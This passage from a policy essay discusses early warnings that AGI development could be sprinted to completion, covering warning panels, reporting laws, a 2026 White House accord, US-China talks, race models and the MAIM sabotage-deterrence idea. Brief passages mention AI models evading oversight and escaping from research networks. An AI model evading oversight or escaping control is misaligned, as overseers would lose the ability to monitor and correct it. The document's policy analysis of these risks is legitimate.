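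The panel should not also decide on the response. If a warning automatically halted training, the panel's members would face strong pressure to withhold it. Grace would still want someone to have a fire warden's authority. The panel could issue the warning, and a named official would then have, say, 14 days to carry out the agreed response or explain publicly why not. Naming the official also addresses the problem that Darley and Latané found, since the official could not expect anyone else to act instead.

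The wording of the warning also needs to be settled beforehand. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A runway warning should therefore give a probability, the change since the last report, and the action it requires. For example, it could read, "We put the chance that a program with ten times current resources could reach AGI within eight years at 40 percent, up from 25 percent in March. Under the agreed plan, this level requires emergency inspections."

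Rehearsal would show whether the plan works. In September 2025, policymakers met in the U.S. Capitol to discuss warning signs of more general AI and "no-regrets" actions the government could take in advance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Such discussions help people agree on what to look for, but a drill would also reveal missing legal powers and officials who each think another department is in charge. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, along with emergency plans that governments prepare early and activate as evidence comes in. A runway drill could start with conflicting indicators, since a real warning probably would too. Regular drills would also make responding routine, which is part of why students leave a dormitory when the fire alarm rings.

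Repeated false alarms reduce officials' trust in a warning panel. Suppose officials think a new panel is equally likely to be careful, with a 20 percent chance of a false alarm each year, or careless, with a 60 percent chance. After one false alarm, they should put the chance that it is careful at 25 percent, and after a second the next year, at 10 percent. A false alarm cuts the odds that the panel is careful to a third, while a year without one doubles them, so it takes more than a year and a half without false alarms to make up for one.

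In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter measured this effect by comparing American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

Stating probabilities partly protects the panel's credibility. If its warnings give a 40 percent chance of an open runway, six in ten of them should turn out wrong, and officials who know this have less reason to lose confidence after the first false alarm. Low-level warnings tied to actions that need few resources also do less damage when they are wrong.

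A false runway alarm is also harder to recognize than a false tornado warning, which is obvious when no tornado comes. If a panel announces that the runway is open and no government sprints, nothing visible happens, even if the panel was right. Officials would probably count this as a false alarm and trust the next warning less. The panel could reduce the problem by including in each warning predictions that outsiders can check within a year, such as how much a tenfold larger budget will speed up work on a particular research problem. It should also give each warning an expiry date, after which it must renew the warning with new evidence or withdraw it.

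## Using the warning for precautions and international agreements

If warnings come as probabilities, a government can decide in advance what it will do at each probability level. Under the cost-loss rule, low-cost measures can start immediately, and drastic ones should wait for strong evidence. Preparations that take years are an exception and should start earlier, because a warning may leave only months to act.

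Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI will arrive. Some are worth having whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from methods that nobody uses today. For governments, these are mostly capacities, such as technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for coordinating with other countries. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict safety requirements in the next few years if AGI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it isn't.

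Chan and colleagues sort policies by purpose. They want governments to see how far companies have automated their research, find ways to steer or slow an intelligence explosion, and help society adapt to one. The table combines the two schemes, though which row each measure belongs in is a matter of judgment. "Moderate" and "strong" roughly correspond to the earlier example's 31 percent chance of an open runway after one alarm and 64 percent chance after two independent alarms.

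| Warning | Visibility | Steering | Adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | Standard company reports; government measurement staff | Security for model weights; research on verification; emergency legal powers | Emergency plans; medical countermeasures; capacity to pay unemployment benefits |
| Moderate | Auditors inside companies; outside tests before companies use new models internally | Isolated networks for automated research; exchange of readings with other governments | Drills; more staff and money for the plans |
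| Strong | Inspections of the largest data centers | Limits on how fast capabilities may rise; pauses in specific research | Activation of the plans |

### Measures that need no alarm

Company reports are the first priority, because without them there would be little to measure. A government also needs people who can interpret the reports. Employing a hundred specialists at $500,000 each per year, including equipment and overhead, would cost $50 million a year, or 0.04 percent of a Manhattan-scale annual budget. They would be useful no matter when AGI arrives, since governments also buy and regulate AI systems.

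Security for model weights matters because anyone who steals them gets the result of a sprint without paying for one. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues (2024) described 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. They thought reaching this level would take years and require government help. A company that started after the warning came would therefore finish too late. Better security also makes it harder for rivals to confirm that nobody is sprinting, so governments need inspection methods that don't expose the weights.

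Some adaptation has to start early for similar reasons. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Sarma and colleagues would let unemployment policy respond to actual job losses, but note that building the system to deliver benefits takes years of legislative and administrative work.

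Some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations would then come too late. A government that takes this possibility seriously should start with what it can finish in months, such as a reporting rule.

### Responses to moderate and strong warnings

Measures taken in response to a moderate warning should be easy to reverse. A government could require outside evaluators to test a model before its developer uses it for AI research, as Chan and colleagues suggest. It could also require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection, which would make it harder for AI systems to escape or for anyone to remove the weights. Both requirements would slow companies down but would do no lasting damage if the warning proved false.

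After a strong warning, a government could limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period. For example, it could forbid a company from using a new model in its research if the model scored more than five points above the strongest model auditors had approved, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress would continue, but auditors would have time to examine each step.

A government could also order data centers to pause particular research workloads. Operators would need a reliable way to distinguish automated AI research from their other customers' work, and they would have to develop and test it long before the order.

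Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by using a poorly designed mechanism to slow every company except a favored one. Writing the criteria before an emergency and applying them to all companies above the same capability level would reduce that risk.

### What developers must report now

Existing laws require some reporting, but most of it concerns dangers from particular models. None of the rules below requires a company to report how much of its AI research is done by AI.

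| Rule | What developers must report | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessments of the most powerful models, due by their release; serious incidents | Models used purely internally; fixed indicators of automation |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Which indicators the summaries must contain |
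| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks; safety incidents within 72 hours | Fixed indicators of automation |
| US federal law | Nothing specific to AI research | Both internal use and indicators |

The EU's extra duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider.

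However, the duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the European market. The law's preamble also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A company that used its best research model only internally could argue that it doesn't have to report it to the AI Office.

California's SB 53 directly addresses developers' internal use of their own models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

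Even so, a company could comply without reporting the figures that matter most for a runway, such as the share of its research that AI leads. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that current mandatory reporting frameworks either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify indicators. The quickest improvement would be to add a few standard figures to the summaries that California already receives.

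These state rules may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration had already revoked the closest federal equivalent, a 2023 order that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. Federal securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important business risks, as Anthropic did in its stock-market filing, but investors and runway analysts need different numbers.

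### The White House accord

The US government has since relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to review frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On September 29 he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

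Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will make an independent assessment, and a committee of the board will oversee the whole system. The agreement also includes a line, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

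The accord covers training, so unlike much of EU law, it applies to models that the public never sees. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Six auditors could therefore produce results that nobody can compare. The accord's four layers also don't limit capabilities or require companies to report automation to the government. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring report that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

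The accord could still help with a runway warning if the companies told their auditors to collect the same indicators. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, so they could do this without a new law.

On October 4 the president also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring says the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027. That report would be an obvious place to specify who in the government should receive a warning and what they should do.

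### Two games on the runway

A country can take the measures described so far on its own. Limiting AI development is harder because a government that accepts a limit may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Levin and Maas expect states on the runway to face a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The table applies the payoffs from the earlier two-developer example to two states. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

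| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B sprints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A sprints | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

As before, each state does better by sprinting whatever the other does, although both would prefer 4 each to 2 each.

In an assurance game, sprinting alone is worth less than shared restraint:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B sprints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
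| A sprints | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Sprinting alone might be worth only 3 if the sprinting state could easily lose control of its AGI, or if the other state might attack before it finished. Each state would then want to hold back if it were more than two-thirds confident that the other would too. *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, describes a situation closer to this one.

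A shared warning can help in the assurance game, but it should come with a joint pledge. Otherwise, each government might assume that the other had just decided to race to build AGI, and lose trust in its rival when cooperation requires more of it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a warning and a pledge change nothing, since each side gains by breaking its promise. What helps is a good chance of catching a cheat early. Let d be the probability that a state detects its rival's secret sprint soon enough to start its own, which leaves both with 2. The cheat's expected payoff is then

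5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d

This falls below 4 when d is greater than one-third. Detection also protects the state that kept its promise, which now expects 2d instead of 0. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, and better detection reduces how much the two sides need to trust each other:

| Chance of detecting a sprint in time | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
| --- | --- |
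| One-third or less | No level is enough |
| 50% | 67% |
| 67% | 40% |
| 90% | 11% |

The payoffs are invented, so the exact percentages mean little, but the example shows why verification matters more than the warning when each side would gain by cheating. The political scientist Arthur Stein, whose 1982 article Levin and Maas cite for the dilemma, similarly argued that international institutions have to monitor states that are tempted to cheat. Agreements that nobody wants to break need little outside enforcement.

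The 67 percent row may be hard to reach for AI, because finding a data center is easier than learning what its chips are being used for.

### Detecting an authoritarian sprint

Levin and Maas give another reason to measure the runway. They argue that if democracies ignore the signs, an authoritarian state might secretly carry out a successful sprint and achieve global dominance. Good metrics would help democratic policymakers judge how likely this is and work together to prevent it.

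The metrics would help detect a secret sprint only indirectly, because they indicate whether a sprint could succeed, not whether anyone has started one. Suppose a rival has a 20 percent chance of secretly sprinting if the runway is open and a 2 percent chance if it is closed. When the runway has a 10 percent chance of being open, the chance of a secret sprint is about 4 percent. If warnings raise the chance of an open runway to 64 percent, the chance of a secret sprint rises to about 14 percent. That increase is a good reason to look harder for a secret program, but it is far from proof that one exists.

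Chinese officials could make the same calculation about the United States. They would have more public evidence, since the White House openly talks of a race, while China's policy looks mainly industrial. A warning system that democracies built to catch authoritarian states could therefore lead Chinese officials to conclude that an American sprint was coming.

Trying to stop a rival's AI program also looks much like trying to beat it. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been able to rent abroad. Washington can present such a rule as a precaution against a dangerous program, but Chinese officials may see it as an attempt to win. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that two Chinese ministries opposed the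 rule.

An alarm with this purpose would also have less data to work from, because no Chinese laboratory would willingly give its figures to a panel whose job was to help other countries defeat it. A panel mandated to report a sprint by any country, including the United States, would be more likely to get data from both sides. National intelligence services could still draw their own conclusions from what it published.

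### Deterrence by sabotage

The most aggressive way to stop a sprint is to attack the project behind it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

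A state would begin by spying on its rival to find out what it was building. It could then have insiders secretly corrupt a training run. After that, it could use a cyberattack to damage a data center or its power supply, and finally bomb the site. Knowing this, no government would expect to finish a sprint, so none would start one. The proposal recommends making these steps clear to everyone and building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

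In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat works by lowering the 5 points that a state gets from sprinting alone. Inspections do the same without risking war between the two countries.

Critics raised several objections to MAIM in 2025. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, since a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM threatens to strike first to keep a rival from acquiring advanced AI. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that governments cannot observe AI progress well enough, so they might miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, doubted that sabotage would stop a program for long.

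Building a large data center takes a year or more, so destroying one might delay a sprint by about a year. A rival would need about four successful attacks to double the length of a 3.5-year sprint, and defenses would improve after each one. Copies of the model's weights would probably survive elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without perfect information or a sharp red line. The Cold War partly supports this, because governments often left unclear exactly what would make them fight. Uncertainty can discourage a cautious government from starting a sprint, but it can also lead a frightened government to attack too soon.

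A runway alarm would make both effects stronger. It would provide the red line that MAIM lacks, which might make the threat more credible. Every government would also learn from it when the time to strike was running out. In the earlier example, a government that attacked after one alarm would be wrong about the runway 69 percent of the time. In those cases, it would have started a conflict with a country that could not have built AGI soon.

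Chan and colleagues recommend that countries clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research. If governments do this, they should at least keep the panel's warning separate from any threat of force. Otherwise companies and officials would have a strong reason to hide the evidence the panel needs.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held the first meeting of an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as 24 часа's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* reported. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott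 Bessent, who leads the American side, said at the time that one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

At a summit in Washington in September, the US and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled another exchange by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China confirmed both. The White House announced no date for the channel to open. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

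In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the American and Chinese governments would each first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The United States has no such federal system, so gaps in its reporting laws also hinder diplomacy. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

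On November 10 Bessent said that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the new chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

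Trump's own position is unclear. He said after the meeting that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these steps deals with a runway. The incident channel is for accidents and attacks, and a country could begin a sprint without either. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 left a similar gap, which they partly filled with narrower agreements. Under one signed in 1988, each side gave at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the date, launch area and impact area.

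An equivalent for AI might require countries and companies to give notice before devoting more than an agreed amount of computing power to automated AI research. Chan and colleagues make a similar proposal for international norms on reporting early-warning indicators.

### Whether agreements must come before the runway

Levin and Maas expect cooperation to become much harder once states believe that the runway is open. Extending the prisoner's dilemma can show when this might happen. Let q be the chance that the runway is open. If the runway is closed, a state that sprints wastes its money and gets 1, while a state that holds back gets 4. If it is open, the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma.

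If the rival holds back, sprinting yields 5q + (1 − q) on average and holding back yields 4, so sprinting is better when q is above 75 percent. If the rival sprints, sprinting yields 2q + (1 − q) on average and holding back yields 4(1 − q), so sprinting is better when q is above 60 percent.

| Chance that the runway is open | If the rival holds back | If the rival sprints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 60% | Hold back | Hold back |
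| 60–75% | Hold back | Sprint |
| Above 75% | Sprint | Sprint |

States therefore face an assurance game before they face a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, the chance of an open runway is 31 percent after one alarm, and neither state wants to sprint. After two alarms it is 64 percent, and each state holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. After three it is 88 percent, and each state sprints even if it trusts the other to hold back.

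States could have much less time to reach an agreement. If a state values winning alone at 20 points instead of 5, sprinting against a restrained rival becomes its better option once the chance of an open runway exceeds 16 percent, so one alarm would be enough to start a race.

Countries have reached arms control agreements both early and late. Twelve countries banned military activity in Antarctica in 1959, and the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had much to give up. Negotiations over atomic energy began in 1946, after the United States had built and used the bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control. But in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy almost 2,700 missiles they had already built and to let each other's inspectors watch.

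The missile treaty shows that states can give up valuable weapons when they can check on each other. But it came four decades after the atomic bomb, and a sprint might last less than four years. If the winner gained a decisive advantage, there would be no later chance to negotiate.

Governments could sign an agreement now with limits that apply only if a joint panel's estimate passes a certain level. This should be easier than agreeing to immediate limits, because neither side would give up anything while the runway looked distant. But each government would have the most reason to withdraw just when the limits took effect.

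Inspections therefore need to be running before then. Governments could start by exchanging compute figures and making trial visits to a few data centers, which would be worth doing even if the runway were decades away. Inspectors could use the trials to measure how often they caught deliberate attempts to hide research, giving both governments an estimate of d before they had to rely on it.

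## Deciding which indicators to publish

A public warning that the runway is open would reach governments that want to start a sprint as well as those that want to prevent one. Whoever measures the runway therefore has to decide which results to publish, how soon, and in how much detail.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He listed many ways this can happen but did not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. His list can therefore help identify how publishing an indicator could cause harm, but it does not settle whether to publish it.

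### Three ways publication could do harm

A list of the obstacles between current systems and AGI would help measure the runway, but it would also help anyone trying to build AGI. Bostrom distinguishes between specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon, and general ideas that a capable developer can work out alone. He also describes a subtler hazard, drawing attention to the most promising of many ideas that are already public. A list of obstacles would mainly pose this last hazard. Karpathy and others, for example, have already publicly named the inability to keep learning after training. But if fifteen expert groups independently named the same five obstacles, a government that wanted to build AGI would know where to spend its money.

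Weaker companies would learn more from such a list than the leading ones, which already know what is holding them back. A panel could reduce this hazard by keeping the items confidential and publishing how closely the groups' lists agreed and how many items came with a workable method.

The second hazard is that a correct reading could set off a sprint to build AGI. The reading gives builders no technical help, but a government could learn from it that a huge budget would probably succeed. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it.

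A wrong reading could also set off a needless sprint. Bostrom's term doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to true information, and the case needs a different remedy. Better measurement and outside review would make wrong readings rarer. They would also make the indicator more credible, so a government would act on it more readily when it correctly showed an open runway.

### The argument for openness

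Levin and Maas deal with these dangers in two sentences. They think the benefits of a shared measure probably outweigh the hazard, and that open discussion is better than "state actors groping privately for answers amidst high uncertainty". Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. Governments will try to find out whether the runway is open even if nobody publishes indicators.
2. Governments that investigate in secret will make more mistakes than they would with public indicators.
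3. Those mistakes are more dangerous than what governments would do with accurate public information.
4. Public indicators help democracies judge whether an authoritarian rival has begun a secret sprint, and cooperate to stop it.

The first premise was doubtful in 2020, when a prominent indicator might have given governments the idea of sprinting towards AGI. The White House now talks openly about a race, so publishing an indicator can do much less harm of this kind.

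The second premise is plausible because secret estimates have few critics, so an agency that wants a larger budget can exaggerate a threat without outsiders noticing. A government can also use public indicators alongside its own intelligence, so they would make its estimate worse only if they were misleading. The premise is therefore most plausible when the indicators come from an independent panel.

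The fourth premise supports sharing indicators among democracies, which doesn't require publishing them. Allied governments could exchange readings in confidence.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which Levin and Maas's account of the runway partly undermines. They expect states on the runway to sprint preemptively, so an accurate report that the runway is open could start the race Levin and Maas want to prevent. However, governments willing to sprint on weak evidence are also the ones that most need a credible report when the runway is closed.

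### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Formal models of technology races give another reason to doubt that accurate information makes rivals more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

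A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The paper compares three situations. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own; they may know only their own; or they may know everyone's. In each case it finds the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

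| Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

When µ is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions, so every kind of race becomes safer. But in each row the danger rises as the teams learn more.

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change who wins, but the cut would certainly make its AI more dangerous if it won. At these values of µ, cutting safety isn't worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, since a strong team can expect to win without them. Risky winners are therefore rare, because a weak team can win only if the other team is also weak.

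When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. When µ is 10, the leader's margin is small enough in 19 percent of races that it cuts precautions. If capabilities are private instead, both teams are weak enough to take risks in only 4 percent of races.

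According to the paper's abstract, more information increases the danger, but its formulas give exceptions to this. For example, when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if teams know only their own capability and 42 percent if they know every team's.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more general exception by dropping the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by g wins with probability

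1 / (1 + exp(−m × g))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 99 percent when m is 50.

Publishing both states' capabilities makes them compete less if they learn they are far apart, but take fewer precautions if they learn they are close. The second effect is stronger only when leads are highly decisive, because when luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, even against a close rival. In one of the paper's examples, public information is more dangerous than private information when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, is above about 6, and safer when m is lower.

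This result matters here because leads probably become more decisive when a runway opens. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be low while researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high once they understand how resources turn into success. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast how long the work would take. Publishing which country is ahead may therefore be fairly safe while essential theory is missing, but become dangerous once only engineering remains.

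It is also uncertain whether a wide gap is reassuring. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work in which a wider gap increases the danger when hostility is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, although this result came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game.

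### Whether ignorance is still an option

The race models concern what rivals know about each other's strength, while a runway indicator measures how much work remains for everyone. But the two are related. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A good runway indicator would end that ignorance and move developers out of the safest column of the table. By this reasoning, it might be better not to measure the runway at all.

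That objection is serious, but it is weaker in 2026 because the leading companies already measure their own progress in detail. Abandoning public measurement would leave only those companies informed. The models also assume that a race is under way in which nobody can inspect a rival or agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for agreements.

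Openness looks better in models where rivals can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies decide how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. The further AI gets ahead of safety research, the more likely a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies may settle into either racing or holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh found, in a two-company model of this kind, that hidden capabilities make holding back harder to sustain. This is probably because a company that will go slowly only while its rival does needs to see how fast the rival is going.

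Information about a rival can be harmful in an uncontrolled race but essential to an agreement, so governments should decide how they will restrain themselves before they start exchanging detailed comparisons.

### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows the risk of estimating a rival's strength in secret. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would believe it was far behind and give in to Soviet demands. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own.

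President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights. He would not publish the evidence, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961 American officials learned that the United States had 40 intercontinental ballistic missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

This history supports Levin and Maas's second premise, since the secret estimates were badly wrong. It gives less support to the idea that accurate information stops a race. The American force grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, after officials learned the truth. By then the program had contractors, military plans and political supporters. A report that the runway is closed would probably do more good before a government commits money than afterward.

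Other cases point the other way. Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite program until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch was public proof that a close rival had succeeded, and the United States put up its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they don't show how often secrecy prevents a race.

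A runway is also much harder to verify than a missile count. Satellite photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but there is no comparable way to observe how much of the remaining work on AGI can be divided among teams.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the future it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chipmakers used it to plan their research, and each company feared falling behind if it didn't match that pace. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

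Runway forecasts could work in the same way. If a respected panel announced that a runway would probably open within three years, investors might pay for the experiments that open it. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance is 20 percent if the panel says nothing, and that each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point through extra investment. If the panel publishes 20 percent, the true chance becomes 30 percent. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 40 percent, because

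20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40

The panel would have made an accurate forecast and doubled the chance of the event. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts if governments respond by limiting AI development, and the panel might then look wrong.

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how their estimates would change under different policies. A panel could do this by reporting the chance of a runway with and without new limits on training. The most sensitive estimate to publish would be how soon a program with ten times current resources could reach AGI. A runway warning depends on that estimate, but a government would also want it before starting a sprint.

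### An illustration: one report, two governments

Suppose a government puts the chance of an open runway at 20 percent. An independent panel has a report that would raise this estimate to 90 percent if positive, or lower it to 2 percent if negative. For these figures to be consistent, the report must have about a 20 percent chance of being positive.

The effect of publication depends on how confident the government must be before it sprints. The table shows what would happen in 100 such situations.

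| The government sprints above | If the panel withholds the report | If the panel publishes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | No sprints | 18 sprints with the runway open, 2 with it closed |
| 10% | 20 sprints with the runway open, 80 with it closed | 18 sprints with the runway open, 2 with it closed |

A government with a 30 percent threshold would not sprint based on its own estimate. If the report is published, that government sprints when the report is positive, which is usually when the runway is open. A government with a 10 percent threshold would sprint without the report, but holds off if a negative report is published, which prevents 78 needless sprints.

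The panel can't be sure which kind of government it faces. To minimize the total number of sprints, it should publish when the chance that the government has the lower threshold is above about 20 percent. The chance may well be that high, because a government that values winning very highly will sprint on weak evidence.

The answer changes if the panel cares only about sprints on an open runway, which are the ones that might succeed. Publication then helps only if the chance of the lower threshold exceeds 92 percent. The argument for publishing therefore depends heavily on how much harm needless sprints do. These sprints waste money and may frighten a rival into starting its own program, but they are unlikely to produce AGI.

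### What developers and evaluators already publish

METR, Epoch AI and the AI companies already publish many of the measures described earlier, so any government can follow these trends. A panel that kept its own version of them secret would therefore protect very little.

Chan and colleagues call companies' reporting of key indicators "incomplete and uneven". Some of it is also too vague to measure anything. For example, they quote Google's statement that AI is used in almost all work that involves writing code, "to different degrees depending on the task". The missing figures, such as how much compute companies use to run AI researchers, would be the most informative about a runway, so publishing them would be riskier than publishing another benchmark score.

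If the panel published nothing, it would also leave the companies' announcements unchallenged. A government that saw only claims of rapid automation, without an independent account of what the systems still can't do, might start a needless sprint toward AGI.

### Four ways to share the results

A panel has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each option below would inform different people and weaken the early warning in a different way.

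| Arrangement | Who learns what | What the fire alarm loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Everyone learns the readings, the methods and who is ahead | Little at first, but companies may learn to manipulate the indicators |
| Delayed or aggregate release | Everyone learns how the field was progressing, but less about who leads now | Lead time, and signs that one company is pulling ahead |
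| Confidential reports to a government | One government learns each company's position | Common knowledge and outside criticism |
| Exchange between rivals | The participating governments learn the same readings | Public pressure to act, and reliability if a government can lie |

Full publication is the most effective warning because nobody can claim to have missed it. It also lets outside experts find mistakes before a government acts on them. But it would let rivals compare their progress, which is dangerous in a close race according to the race models.

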